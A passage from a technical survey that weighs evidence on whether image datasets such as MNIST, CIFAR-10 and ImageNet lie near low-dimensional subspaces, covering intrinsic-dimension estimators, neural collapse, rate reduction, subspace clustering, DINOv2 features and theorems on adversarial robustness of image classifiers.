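| 8 | 6.1 | 11.8 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 19.0 |
| 32 | 16.0 | 27.9 |
| 64 | 20.0 | 31.9 |
| 128 | 20.0 | 31.3 |

Doubling the generator's inputs from 64 to 128 did not change the estimated dimension. The generator may ignore many of its inputs, so that the images really do have a lower dimension, but another experiment by Pope and colleagues suggests that the estimator gives values that are too low. They added noise from a 2,560-dimensional cube to CIFAR-10, which guarantees a dimension of at least 2,560, and the estimates were between 136 and 197. They attribute the shortfall to too few samples.

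The real ImageNet has far more than 10,000 images, so its ceiling should be higher than the one in the table. Even so, 26 to 43 is better read as a rough floor than as a measurement. (It isn't a strict floor, because with many neighbors the method can also read too high, as it does for 8 free inputs.)

### Why the estimates run low

In $d$ dimensions, halving the typical distance to the nearest neighbor takes $2^d$ times as many images, or about 67 million times as many at $d=26$. No dataset is dense enough for neighbors to be local, so a ball that reaches the tenth neighbor also extends past the edge of the data in many directions. The number of images in the ball then grows more slowly than $r^d$, and the formula underestimates the dimension.

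*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* tested this on simulated data of known dimension, using Pope and colleagues' estimator and a simpler one, TwoNN, which uses only the first two neighbors. Both estimators read low, and the error grew sharply with the true dimension. What they try to estimate is the limit

$$\lim_{r\to0}\frac{\log\mu(B(x,r))}{\log r},$$

where $\mu(B(x,r))$ is the share of the distribution within a distance $r$ of $x$. Real data stop well short of $r=0$.

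The paper also gives reason to doubt comparisons between estimates, which would still work if the bias were constant. It proves that a map that stretches distances by at most a fixed factor can't raise this dimension, and most neural networks are such maps. Yet when researchers estimate the dimension of image data at each layer of a network, the estimates usually rise through the early layers, even within a single ImageNet class. Since the true dimension of the pixels must be at least that of every later layer, either the estimates for the middle layers are too high or the estimate for the pixels is too low. Given the bias, it seems more likely that the pixel estimate is too low.

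Differences in contrast distort some estimates further. In *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, Huang, Chen and Chung (2026) examined DANCo, a leading estimator that uses both distances and angles between neighbors. They simulated 70-dimensional data and gave the points unequal amplitudes, much as photographs differ in contrast. DANCo's estimate was 22.8, but it rose to 71.9 when they divided out the amplitudes. On ImageNet photographs of koalas, their five estimators gave between 21 and 45. Equalizing the images' contrast raised two of those estimates to 70 and 72.

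The table lists the estimates for raw pixels. The whole-dataset estimates are from Pope and colleagues, and the single-class estimates are from Huang and colleagues, who used two classes from each dataset.

| Estimate | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset, nearest neighbors | 7–13 | 13–26 | 26–43 |
| Whole dataset, TwoNN | 15 | 11 | none |
| Whole dataset, distances along a neighbor graph | 7 | 7 | none |
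| Whole dataset, GeoMLE (combines several neighborhood sizes) | 25 | 96 | none |
| Single classes, five estimators | 12–20 | 16–34 | 21–59 |

Estimators based on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, give much larger values. Huang and colleagues cite a range of 66 to 152 for individual MNIST digits, so published estimates differ by a factor of ten or more even for the simplest dataset. If the larger values are right, a 12-dimensional subspace can only coarsely approximate a digit's images, because a subspace can't contain a set of higher dimension than its own.

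### The participation ratio

A different way to count dimensions starts from the variances $\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\dots$ along the principal components. The participation ratio is

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

If $m$ components have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is $m$. *Learning Efficient Coding of Natural Images with Maximum Manifold Capacity Representations* (2023) uses this ratio to compare the features of different networks.

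The participation ratio measures how evenly variance is spread over straight directions, not the number of local degrees of freedom. For the single moving pixel, it is close to the number of positions, although only the pixel's position varies. It can also be far smaller than the number of degrees of freedom. A Gaussian cloud whose variance in the $i$-th direction is $1/i^2$ fills all 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10's pixel space, but its participation ratio is 2.5.

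The ImageNet crops resemble the second case. One component has 24% of the variance, which limits the ratio to at most $1/0.24^2$, or about 17, however the remaining variance is distributed. This limit is below Pope and colleagues' estimates, but it mostly reflects how much photographs differ in brightness, so it doesn't mean that 17 dimensions are enough to describe them.

Comparing the ratio at two scales is more informative. *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (2020) computes it for a whole dataset and for the nearest neighbors of single points. If the local value is much smaller than the global one, the data either curve or consist of separate pieces, provided there are enough neighbors for a reliable estimate. Such comparisons are hard to find for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet pixels.

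### Pieces of uneven dimension

Brown and colleagues used Pope and colleagues' estimator to find that dimension varies between classes. Their results are consistent with some classes, such as 1s and 7s in MNIST, sharing a piece, and they consider the ImageNet estimates less reliable because each class has few images. When they gave the generator for each piece as many inputs as that piece's estimated dimension, the generated images were no better than when every generator had the same number of inputs.

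One of their results suggests that the pieces need not be classes. On CIFAR-100, where one generator per class did badly, using one generator per cluster found by an algorithm improved the FID score from 145.0 to 134.3. On CIFAR-10, one generator per cluster also beat a single generator, though by less than one generator per class did.

They also leave open whether the dimension varies within a piece. Wang and Wang (2024), in *CW Complex Hypothesis for Image Data*, argue that it does. A CW complex is a shape made by gluing parts of different dimensions together along their boundaries, like a sheet of paper with threads attached. To show how images could form one, they drew 50,000 pictures of a rectangle and a disk, with a separate number controlling each shape's size and position. The pictures mostly vary in two directions. But when one shape hides the other or leaves the frame, changing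 the unseen shape has no effect, so only one direction remains. About 27% of the pictures lay near such one-dimensional parts. Optional details can add directions, since a portrait with a beard can vary in ways that one without can't.

Their test for real images uses the average log ratio at each point, $m(x)$, which is the inverse of the local dimension estimate. On a smooth surface of dimension $d$, $m(x)$ behaves like an average of $k-1$ independent random quantities with mean $1/d$ and variance $1/d^2$, so

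$$I_k=\frac{(k-1)\operatorname{Var}(m)}{(\operatorname{E}m)^2}$$

should be about 1. For random points on ellipsoids it was. For the rectangles and disks it was 17 with $k=100$. Every class that they tested in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet came out well above 1, with MNIST generally lower than the others.

Differences in contrast could also push $I_k$ above 1, even if the dimension were constant. In Huang and colleagues' simulated data, the squared distance between two points is roughly proportional to the sum of their squared amplitudes. A point with a large amplitude is therefore about equally far from all its neighbors, as it would be in a high-dimensional space, while the distances from a point with a small amplitude vary more.

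Variation in the data's dimension would also be a minor problem for the union-of-subspaces model, since a lower-dimensional part of the data can lie in the same subspace as a higher-dimensional part. Curvature is a bigger problem, and Wang and Wang assume, but do not test, that the data are locally flat.

### Curvature

Curvature measures how fast the tangent plane turns as you move along a surface. If a surface bends with radius $R$, it leaves its tangent plane by about $s^2/2R$ after a short distance $s$. Measuring curvature at a point requires more neighbors than the surface has dimensions, all close enough that the plane hasn't turned much between them.

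Measuring curvature requires images that are close together, which image datasets don't provide. Shifting a ten-pixel-wide square by one pixel moves a CIFAR-10 image by a Euclidean distance of 7.7, and a plane fitted to neighbors farther away than that averages over any curvature in between. Perhaps for this reason, curvature figures for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet pixels are hard to find. The available calculation, by Wakin and colleagues, is for idealized moving shapes, and it shows that the tangent plane keeps turning at every finer level of detail.

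### What diffusion models reveal

Diffusion models can compensate for the shortage of neighbors, because a network trained on the whole dataset has learned something about the directions around each image. The core of a diffusion model is a denoiser, a network that estimates the clean image from a noisy one. The denoiser's Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of every output value with respect to every input value. Its rank is the number of independent directions in which the output can change when the input changes slightly.

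*Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2024) models images as a mixture of low-rank Gaussians, each confined to an affine subspace. The ideal denoiser for one Gaussian removes all noise outside its subspace and shrinks each direction inside it by the same factor as in the patch models, so the rank of the denoiser's Jacobian equals the dimension of the subspace.

Wang and colleagues use the model to explain why diffusion models need so few training images. For arbitrary distributions, the number required grows exponentially with the number of pixels. They prove that training the network is equivalent to subspace clustering if the subspaces are orthogonal, pass through the origin and have equal dimensions, and if the network has a matching form. Under these conditions, the number of images required grows only in proportion to the dimension of the subspaces.

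For real images, the Jacobian's rank was measured as the number of singular values needed to reach 98% of their total squared size. At the noise level where the rank was lowest, it averaged 10.8 for CIFAR-10, out of a possible 3,072. Across four image datasets, an ordinary diffusion model began to produce mostly new pictures instead of copies once it had about 630 training images per estimated dimension, or about 6,800 for CIFAR-10. This proportionality fits the theory, but the test is narrow because the four estimated dimensions only ranged from 10.8 to 16.7.

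*Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of celebrity faces. The rank was below a tenth of the full dimension at middle noise levels and rose to nearly all of it for almost clean images and almost pure noise.

But the rank can be low at one noise level even if the images don't lie on a subspace, because noise hides every direction whose variance is much smaller than the noise variance. The Gaussian cloud with variances $1/i^2$ fills the whole space, yet the 98% rule gives it a rank of 27 when the noise variance is a hundredth of the largest variance, and a rank of 2 under very heavy noise.

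The noise levels are also a poor match for attacks. Noise with the same L2 norm as a perturbation of size 0.5 has a standard deviation of only 0.009 per value, where the images are almost clean. The high rank at that level isn't evidence against low-dimensional images because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the design of their denoiser makes it return its input nearly unchanged when there is almost no noise, whatever the data look like.

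The measurement is also local, because each Jacobian is computed at a single noisy image. A denoiser trained on data from a curved surface would have low-rank Jacobians too, since the surface has a tangent plane at every point. However, Chen and colleagues found that the denoiser is close to linear over fairly large steps and that an editing direction found on one image often works on others, so the local subspaces have something in common. Wang and colleagues themselves describe the mixture as a local approximation to curved surfaces.

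They also ran something close to a global test. They modeled each class as a single affine subspace, with 20 dimensions for MNIST and 200 for CIFAR-10, and generated images from this model. They then measured how far these images were from those an ordinary diffusion model made from the same starting noise. They used one Gaussian for the whole dataset as a baseline.

| Dataset | One Gaussian | One subspace per class | Improvement |
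|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 72.62 | 57.56 | 21% |
| MNIST | 69.12 | 62.53 | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 33.55 | 31.29 | 7% |

On CIFAR-10, the class subspaces reproduced the coarse layout of the images but not the fine detail, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of their assumptions. The ten subspaces, with 200 dimensions each, were only slightly better than treating all the images as one group.

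### Which claims survive in pixel space

Images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, but the number of directions is very uncertain. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it is probably at least in the tens and could well be in the hundreds.

There is reasonable evidence that MNIST and CIFAR-10 images fall into separate pieces, and less evidence that ImageNet images do. The pieces match the classes only approximately, and nobody has shown that each piece holds exactly one class.

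Whole classes of images do not seem to be flat. For CIFAR-10, the clustering failures and the poor fit of 200-dimensional class subspaces are both evidence against flatness. For ImageNet there is almost no direct evidence, but what is known about edges, pose and backgrounds suggests a worse fit than for CIFAR-10. Local flatness remains plausible, and for MNIST it is useful in practice. Pal and colleagues need more than local flatness, because their subspaces have to fit every image of a class to within a small distance. Photographs very likely don't meet this condition unless some transformation flattens the classes first.

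## How trained encoders push image features towards subspaces

An encoder is a network, or part of one, that turns an image into a vector of numbers called features. Training can bring the features of a class close to a subspace even if the images are far from one. Ordinary classification training does this if it continues for long enough, but it reduces each class's features to a single point. Rate reduction is a training method designed to produce larger subspaces.

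### Neural collapse

Most image classifiers end in a linear layer, which scores each class by a weighted sum of the features. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. It keeps falling after the network classifies every training image correctly, because the network can still become more confident. For features of a fixed length, the probability of the correct class is highest in one direction, which is the same for every image in the class. The loss therefore does not reward the network for keeping the features of two cat images distinct.

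In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 networks on seven datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and continued long after the training error was almost zero. The features of each class shrank towards their mean. The class means, measured from the overall mean, became equally long and equally far apart. The weights of the final layer lined up with the class means, and the classifier came to choose the class with the nearest mean. The authors called this neural collapse, and proved that the last two properties follow from the others if the final layer is optimal for the features it receives.

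The class means form a simplex, which is an equilateral triangle for three classes and a regular tetrahedron for four. With $C$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two centered means is

$$-\frac{1}{C-1},$$

the lowest value that all pairs can share. The angle is 96.4° for ten classes and very nearly 90° for ImageNet's 1,000.

A class that has shrunk to a point lies on the line from the origin through that point, so a fully collapsed network produces an exact union of one-dimensional subspaces. This union is degenerate because the data occupy only one point on each line, with no variation left within a class. The lines are also not independent, because the centered class means add up to zero. With ten classes, the lines span only nine dimensions. With two classes, the means are exact opposites and lie on the same line, so a classifier that picks the nearest linear subspace could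 not separate them.

### Collapse on test images

Papyan and colleagues measured the shrinkage on training images. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, repeated the measurement on test images from CIFAR-10, MNIST and three other small datasets. They divided the average squared distance between a feature and its class mean by the average squared distance between the class means and the overall mean. This ratio fell close to zero for training images in most cases, but for test images it stayed well above the training value with every dataset and network. Test features did not collapse even under a weaker definition that allows a feature to land on any cluster center, not only the one for its own class.

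When Hui and his coauthors increased the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 12,500 to 50,000, the test features became more tightly grouped but still did not collapse.

They did not test ImageNet, but the accuracies that Papyan and colleagues report limit how far collapse can hold there. If the classifier picks the nearest class mean, every misclassified image has features closer to the wrong mean than to the right one. The three ImageNet networks ended training with test accuracies between 50% and 64%, so this would be true of more than a third of the test images. (Papyan and colleagues used only 600 training images per class and no data augmentation, which partly explains the low accuracy.) Two of the three networks also became slightly less accurate on test images while their training features were collapsing.

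### Rate reduction

Yu, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations*, designed a loss that preserves differences within a class. It uses the coding rate, which is roughly the number of bits per image needed to record the features to within an error $\varepsilon$. For $m$ feature vectors of dimension $d$, stacked as the columns of a matrix $Z$, the coding rate is

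$$R(Z)=\frac12\log\det\Big(I+\frac{d}{m\varepsilon^2}ZZ^\top\Big)=\frac12\sum_i\log\Big(1+\frac{d\,\sigma_i^2}{m\varepsilon^2}\Big),$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $Z$. Directions in which the features barely vary compared with the allowed error add almost nothing. The rate is therefore high when the features spread over many directions and low when they lie near a small subspace.

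If $Z_j$ holds the $m_j$ features of class $j$, training maximizes the rate of the whole minus the weighted rates of the classes:

$$\Delta R=R(Z)-\sum_{j}\frac{m_j}{m}R(Z_j).$$

This objective, called maximal coding rate reduction or MCR², spreads the dataset out while compressing each class. The total squared length of each class's features is fixed, because otherwise the network could raise the score by making its outputs larger. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) still measures the quality of a representation by this difference.

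To see why the best solution puts the classes on orthogonal subspaces, imagine rotating all the features of one class together. The singular values of $Z_j$ don't change, so its own rate stays the same. But the rate of the whole obeys

$$R(Z)\le\sum_j\frac12\log\det\Big(I+\frac{d}{m\varepsilon^2}Z_jZ_j^\top\Big),$$

with equality only if the classes are mutually orthogonal. Any overlapping arrangement can therefore be improved by rotating the classes apart, as long as the feature space has room for them all.

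The number of dimensions per class depends on the logarithm, which rises steeply at first and then flattens. Spreading a class's features over more directions raises both its own rate and the rate of the whole. With ten equal classes, the increase in the class's own rate is weighted by only a tenth, so spreading out improves the objective. Yu and colleagues prove that, if $\varepsilon$ is small enough, each class fills every dimension available to it, with equal energy in all of them except possibly one. An earlier loss, called OLE, also favors orthogonal classes but has the same value whatever their dimension, and training with it typically produces one dimension per class.

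They also computed the objective for simulated features, with ten classes and 128 features per image:

| Simulated features | $\Delta R$ |
|---|---|
| Ten orthogonal lines | 20.7 |
| Random vectors with random labels | 39.2 |
| 12-dimensional subspaces, not orthogonal | 74.2 |
| 12-dimensional subspaces, orthogonal | 116.6 |

Random vectors have a higher rate reduction than perfectly separated lines in the simulation because it has only about 100 vectors per class, too few to fill a 128-dimensional space. With unlimited data, the rate reduction for random vectors would fall to zero, so a positive value on a small sample is not evidence of structure.

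Yu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, to output 128 features for each CIFAR-10 image. The features of each class filled about a dozen dimensions and were almost orthogonal to those of other classes, and all the classes together filled nearly 120 dimensions. When the same kind of network was trained with cross-entropy, its features filled only slightly more than ten dimensions for all the classes combined.

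The figure of a dozen dimensions per class depends on the size of the encoder's output, so it does not measure the dimension of a CIFAR-10 class. Ten orthogonal subspaces in a 128-dimensional space can average at most 12.8 dimensions each, and training with this objective spreads the features across all the available dimensions. With 512 outputs, the theory would predict about 50 dimensions per class for the same images.

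A nearest-subspace classifier on these features got 92.2% of test images right. It subtracts each class's mean first, so strictly speaking its subspaces are affine. Accuracy hardly depended on the subspaces' dimension, staying between 92.2% and 92.7% for 10 to 50 principal components. It was more sensitive to the training settings, and fell to 82.3% when the network was trained on batches of 500 images instead of 1,000. Nearest-subspace classifiers do poorly on CIFAR-10 pixels, so the encoder makes a large difference, but accuracy alone doesn't measure how close the features lie to their subspaces.

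### White-box transformers

A transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each one by a vector called a token. Its attention layers mix information between tokens. *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023) derives a transformer called CRATE from rate reduction. Each CRATE layer carries out one step of an optimization. The attention part moves the tokens towards a set of learned subspaces, and the next part makes them sparse, so that most of their entries are zero. Researchers call the design "white-box" because every operation has a known purpose.

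With about 23 million parameters, CRATE classifies about 71% of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with about 72% for an ordinary vision transformer of similar size. Its designers made the simplest choices they could and didn't try to match the best transformers. In 2024, Yang and colleagues redesigned the sparsifying step, pretrained a larger version on the bigger ImageNet-21K dataset, and reached 85.1%.

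*Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining* (2026) simplifies the sparsifying step to a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. LeJEPA, a separate training objective that needs no labels, takes over spreading the features out. The resulting network has about 31% fewer parameters than CRATE and almost the same accuracy on CIFAR-10, 88.9% against 89.2%.

These networks show that a design based on subspaces can classify photographs well. They are weaker evidence for class subspaces, because CRATE's subspaces describe patches, and a patch of fur can lie near the same subspace whether it comes from a cat or a dog.

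### Clustering learned features

Most of the successful subspace clustering methods rely on self-expression. If a point lies on a subspace with enough other data points, it is a linear combination of them. The methods therefore look for a matrix of coefficients $C$ that minimizes

$$\frac12\|ZC-Z\|_F^2+\lambda\,\theta(C),$$

where $\theta$ is a penalty that favors, for example, using few points, and usually stops a point from representing itself. Two points with a large coefficient between them probably share a subspace, so a standard graph-clustering algorithm can recover the groups from $C$.

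The coefficient matrix has one entry for each pair of images, or 2.5 billion for CIFAR-10's training set. SENet, a self-expressive network that Zhang, You and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids storing the matrix by training a neural network to compute the coefficient for any two data points from the points themselves, as *Inv-SENnet* (2022) describes. On features learned by rate reduction, SENet puts roughly three-quarters of CIFAR-10 images in the right group. *Learning Deep Representation with Energy-Based Self-Expressiveness for Subspace Clustering* (2021) reports that SENet's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST is between 71% and 73%, depending on the number of images.

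The best results start from CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained on several hundred million pairs of images and captions. In 2023, Chu, Tong and colleagues used rate reduction to refine CLIP's features and cluster them at the same time. They reached a clustering accuracy of about 97% on CIFAR-10 and 66% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Subspace clustering on raw CIFAR-10 pixels reaches about 25%.

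Some earlier claims for deep subspace clustering did not hold up. *Deep Subspace Clustering Networks* (2017) introduced a popular method that trains the encoder and the coefficients together. It uses an autoencoder, which is an encoder followed by a decoder that reconstructs the image, and adds the self-expression loss, which is meant to push the features towards subspaces. *A Critique of Self-Expressive Deep Subspace Clustering* (Haeffele, You and Vidal, 2020) showed that the combined loss often doesn't have this effect. Vidal helped to invent sparse subspace clustering, so the criticism comes from someone sympathetic to the approach.

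The simplest problem is that the network can shrink all the features and the decoder can scale them back up. This leaves the reconstruction unchanged while the self-expression loss falls towards zero, whatever the shape of the data.

Fixing the overall size of the features doesn't solve the problem. Haeffele and colleagues prove that, with the sparsity penalty and exact self-expression, the best solution sends every point to the origin except two, which are copies of each other up to sign. Each of the two represents the other, and the rest need no representation. With another common penalty, all the points end up on one line. If every feature must have the same length, each point needs only one copy or mirror image of itself, so the number of groups is almost arbitrary. Reconstruction doesn't rule out such solutions, because a decoder can recover images from features that are extremely close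 together as long as they aren't identical. In an experiment on 100 points from two parabolas, nearly all the features ended up close to the origin.

They also reran the original experiments on Extended Yale B (38 faces under changing light), COIL100 (100 objects) and ORL (another set of faces). The original method cleans up the coefficient matrix before clustering, by removing small entries and applying an older algorithm. Haeffele and colleagues applied the same cleanup to simpler methods. "Full method" is the autoencoder with the self-expression loss:

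| Dataset | Cleanup | Raw pixels | Autoencoder alone | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale B | yes | 94.4% | 97.1% | 96.8% |
| Yale B | no | 68.7% | 72.0% | 59.1% |
| COIL100 | yes | 66.5% | 68.3% | 65.0% |
| COIL100 | no | 47.5% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| ORL | yes | 78.1% | 83.4% | 84.1% |
| ORL | no | 72.7% | 73.7% | 73.5% |

The full method is best in only one of the six rows, by less than a percentage point. The cleanup makes a much larger difference on Yale B and COIL100.

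Many of these methods also cannot process new images, because they learn coefficients only for the training images. *Robust Self-Supervised Convolutional Neural Network for Subspace Clustering and Classification* (2020) points out that even a version designed to handle new images had never been tested on any.

The proofs of collapse don't apply to SENet when its input features are fixed, because there is then no encoder that could distort them. Rate reduction is also less prone to collapse, because its first term penalizes features that all bunch together. But if the encoder can map the training images anywhere, the highest possible $\Delta R$ depends only on the sizes of the groups, not on which images are in them. A grouping that separates cats from trucks then scores no better than a random one with the same group sizes, so training finds sensible groups only because the encoder's architecture,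 initial weights or training data make them easier to reach.

### From flat features to flat images

Features that lie near a linear subspace are poor evidence that the images do too, because an encoder can flatten curved data. For example, if two classes of data lie on concentric spheres, an encoder that outputs only the distance from the center maps each class to a single point.

Training features can collapse to a simplex even when the labels are meaningless. Haeffele and colleagues note that a reasonably flexible network can place a finite set of images almost anywhere in feature space. Several of the proofs of neural collapse that Hui and colleagues list treat the training features as free variables, so they don't use any property of images. In the models these proofs analyze, random labels produce the same simplex as real ones. A network trained on random labels can't classify new images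 accurately, so only results on held-out images can provide evidence about the classes.

Yu and colleagues randomly changed some of CIFAR-10's training labels. With half of the labels corrupted, a network trained with rate reduction reached 84.3% test accuracy, compared with 60.4% for one trained with cross-entropy. From the coding rates during training, they concluded that the rate reduction network was compressing only the correctly labeled images. Real classes therefore seem easier to push towards subspaces than random ones, at least with this network and training schedule. Yu and colleagues say the reason is unknown.

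Their experiments also show how much labels contribute. When they trained the network with labels, subspace clustering of the training features was over 99% accurate. When they instead treated 50 altered versions of each image as a class of their own, the same architecture reached 57.0%, or 68.4% with an adjusted loss that compressed the features before expanding them. A simple clustering method achieves only 22.9% on pixels, so the network learned much of the class structure without labels. Labels added about another 31 percentage points, although the supervised figure is for training images whose labels the network had already seen.

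Even the unlabeled result uses some human knowledge about classes. The altered versions were cropped, flipped or recolored, and people chose these changes because they rarely affect which class an image belongs to. CLIP's training uses more of this knowledge, because captions often name the object in the picture.

A stricter test uses classes the encoder never had to distinguish. Hui and colleagues trained a network to separate CIFAR-10 vehicles from animals, using four classes of each, and then retrained it to tell all eight apart. Networks whose features had collapsed further in the first stage did worse in the second. In the extreme case, where all the animals map to one point and all the vehicles to another, no classifier using those features can get more than two of the eight classes right. Collapsed features therefore reflect the labels used in training rather than a natural division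 of the images.

This experiment measures accuracy after retraining the whole network, so it doesn't show whether an unseen class lies near a subspace. To find out, one could train an encoder on nine CIFAR-10 classes, fit a subspace to half the images of the tenth, and measure how far the other half lie from it. Results of this kind are hard to find.

The intrinsic dimension of a class's features puts a lower bound on that of its images, but no upper bound. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* proves that most networks can't raise intrinsic dimension, and the proof also holds separately for each piece of a union. So if the features of a class really fill 12 dimensions, its images must vary in at least 12 directions. But an encoder can discard any number of directions, so a class whose features have collapsed to a point could have had any dimension in pixel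 space.

### Sums of mixtures in DINOv2

DINOv2 is an encoder that Meta trained without labels on a very large image collection, and many vision systems use its features. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the shape of these features in *Into the Rabbit Hull* and proposed an alternative to linear directions and subspaces.

Under the linear representation hypothesis, each token is a combination of a few directions from a large set of nearly orthogonal ones. Starting from this hypothesis, researchers learned 32,000 directions from 1.4 million ImageNet images and approximated each token as a combination of eight. This explained more than 88% of the variation in the tokens, which have 768 numbers each. The result is technically a union of subspaces, with one subspace for each choice of eight directions. But there are about $2.7\times10^{31}$ such choices, so the description is as loose as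 sparse coding of image patches, and the subspaces don't correspond to classes.

Several findings did not fit this picture well. Many of the learned directions were more closely aligned than random ones would be. Others came in opposite pairs, such as those for white and black shirts. Information about a token's position was spread across most tokens instead of appearing in only a few. The tokens of a single image also formed a connected, low-dimensional set, even after the position information was removed.

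Fel and colleagues propose that each token is a sum of convex mixtures. A convex mixture is a weighted average whose weights are at least zero and add up to one. The points being averaged are called archetypes, and they come in groups, perhaps one for animals, one for colors and one for textures. The token for a patch of a brown rabbit would be the sum of a mixture that is mostly "rabbit", one that is mostly "brown" and one that is mostly "fluffy". The possible mixtures within a group form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape with archetypes at its corners. Adding every point of one polytope to every point of another gives a Minkowski sum, so the proposal is called the Minkowski representation hypothesis.

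Part of the argument comes from how transformers work. An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens, with positive weights that sum to one. The layer then adds the outputs of its heads, so its output is exactly a sum of convex mixtures. However, the vectors being averaged change from image to image, and the network then adds the result to the token's previous value and passes it through further layers. This therefore doesn't prove that a fixed set of archetypes describes the final features of all images.

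The experimental evidence, which Fel and colleagues call preliminary, is also compatible with other shapes. They found that mixtures of only ten archetypes per image reconstruct the image's tokens about as well as the 32,000 directions do. But any ten points lie in an affine subspace of at most nine dimensions, so the same result would occur if each image's tokens lay near a small flat piece of such a subspace.

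In another test, straight lines between two tokens quickly moved away from the data, while paths that went from one neighboring token to the next stayed close to it. Those paths stay close almost by construction, because they go through real tokens. The straight-line result is harder to interpret, because a Minkowski sum of convex shapes is convex and so contains the straight line between any two of its points. The lines might leave the data because different tokens use different groups of archetypes, which the hypothesis allows, or because some mixtures are rare, but curved data would give the same result.

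If the hypothesis is right, class subspaces in DINOv2 are unlikely to be orthogonal. Rabbits and dogs would use different animal archetypes but share the mixtures for color, texture and position, so their features would form roughly parallel, bounded pieces with many directions in common. Fel and colleagues also found that classifiers rely partly on directions that are active everywhere in the image except on the object, so class information isn't confined to the object's tokens.

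The groups of archetypes would be hard to identify even with perfect data, because the same shape can be written as a Minkowski sum in several ways. A regular hexagon, for example, is the sum of three line segments and also the sum of two triangles. Fel and colleagues suggest using the attention weights and earlier layers to choose between these decompositions, since the final features alone are not enough.

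## From small-volume support to a robust classifier

A robust classifier exists whenever the images of different classes are far enough apart. Classes that lie in low-dimensional subspaces can be this far apart if the angles between the subspaces are wide. Small volume alone does not guarantee this separation. In CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the measured distances between classes are large compared with adversarial perturbations, but they are weak evidence about images outside the datasets.

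### When no classifier can be robust

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved that every classifier is fragile if the data are spread out enough. Their simplest case puts all the data on the unit sphere in $n$ dimensions. Take a class $c$ that the classifier assigns to at most half of the sphere, and let $V_c$ be the class's peak density relative to a uniform distribution. A random example of this class is either misclassified already, or within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a point with a different label, with probability at least

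$$1-V_c\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\;e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

The region where the classifier assigns a different label covers at least half of the sphere. By an isoperimetric inequality, enlarging this region by $\varepsilon$ captures at least as much area as enlarging a half-sphere by $\varepsilon$. In high dimensions, the enlarged region covers nearly the whole sphere, because most of a sphere's area lies close to its equator. Only the points outside it are safe, and their probability under the class distribution is at most their share of the area times $V_c$.

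With CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound is $1-1.3\times10^{-7}\,V_c$. A class spread evenly over half of the sphere has $V_c=2$, so almost none of its examples are safe. But for a CIFAR-10 image of length 28, the usual $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5 corresponds to only $\varepsilon=0.018$. The bound then drops to 23% for $V_c=2$ and is vacuous once $V_c$ exceeds 2.6.

For images with values between 0 and 1, the corresponding $\ell_2$ bound is $1-U_c\,e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}/(2\pi\varepsilon)$, where $U_c$ is the peak density. This bound also depends heavily on how spread out the class is. If the values were uniform between 0.25 and 0.75, $U_c$ would be $2^{3072}$ and the bound would be vacuous for any $\varepsilon$ below about 18. Photographs are far less spread out than that, so the theorem doesn't rule out robust classifiers for them.

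High dimension alone does not make classifiers easy to attack either. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by turning each pixel into a block of identical pixels, and proved that the limits on robustness stay the same relative to the norm of the image. Digits of 56 by 56 pixels have about as many values as CIFAR-10 images, but CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to attack, even after training on adversarial examples. Shafahi and colleagues attribute at least part of this difference to CIFAR-10 images being more spread out.

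Having zero volume doesn't guarantee an escape. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a generator turns $d$ Gaussian random numbers into an image and stretches distances by a factor of at most $L$. When $d$ is smaller than the number of pixels, the images have no volume and their peak density is infinite. But if the classifier gives no label to more than half of the images, the share of images within a distance $\eta$ of a differently labeled one is still at least

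$$1-\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)}.$$

At $\eta=2L$ that is 83%. The generator's images form one connected piece, so the classifier has to draw its boundaries through the data.

For a generator with 100 inputs trained on CIFAR-10, Fawzi and colleagues calculate that under any classifier, a quarter of the images have adversarial examples within a tenth of the image's length. For an image of length 28, that distance is 2.8, more than five times the usual limit of 0.5, so the bound does not rule out a classifier that is robust at that limit. They also point out that a separate generator for each class would not count as smooth, so a union of well-separated pieces can escape the bound.

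Their results also cover perturbations that lead off the set of natural images. Suppose a classifier resists any change of size $r$ that turns one natural image into another. Replacing each input with the nearest natural image before classifying it makes the classifier resist changes of size $r/2$ in every direction. High codimension therefore need not reduce robustness by more than half, at least if one can find the nearest natural image.

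### Two meanings of concentration

Small-volume concentration means that nearly all of a distribution's probability lies in a tiny part of the input space, which leaves room between classes. Concentration of measure means that any set of moderate probability, once slightly enlarged, contains almost all the probability, which is bad for robustness.

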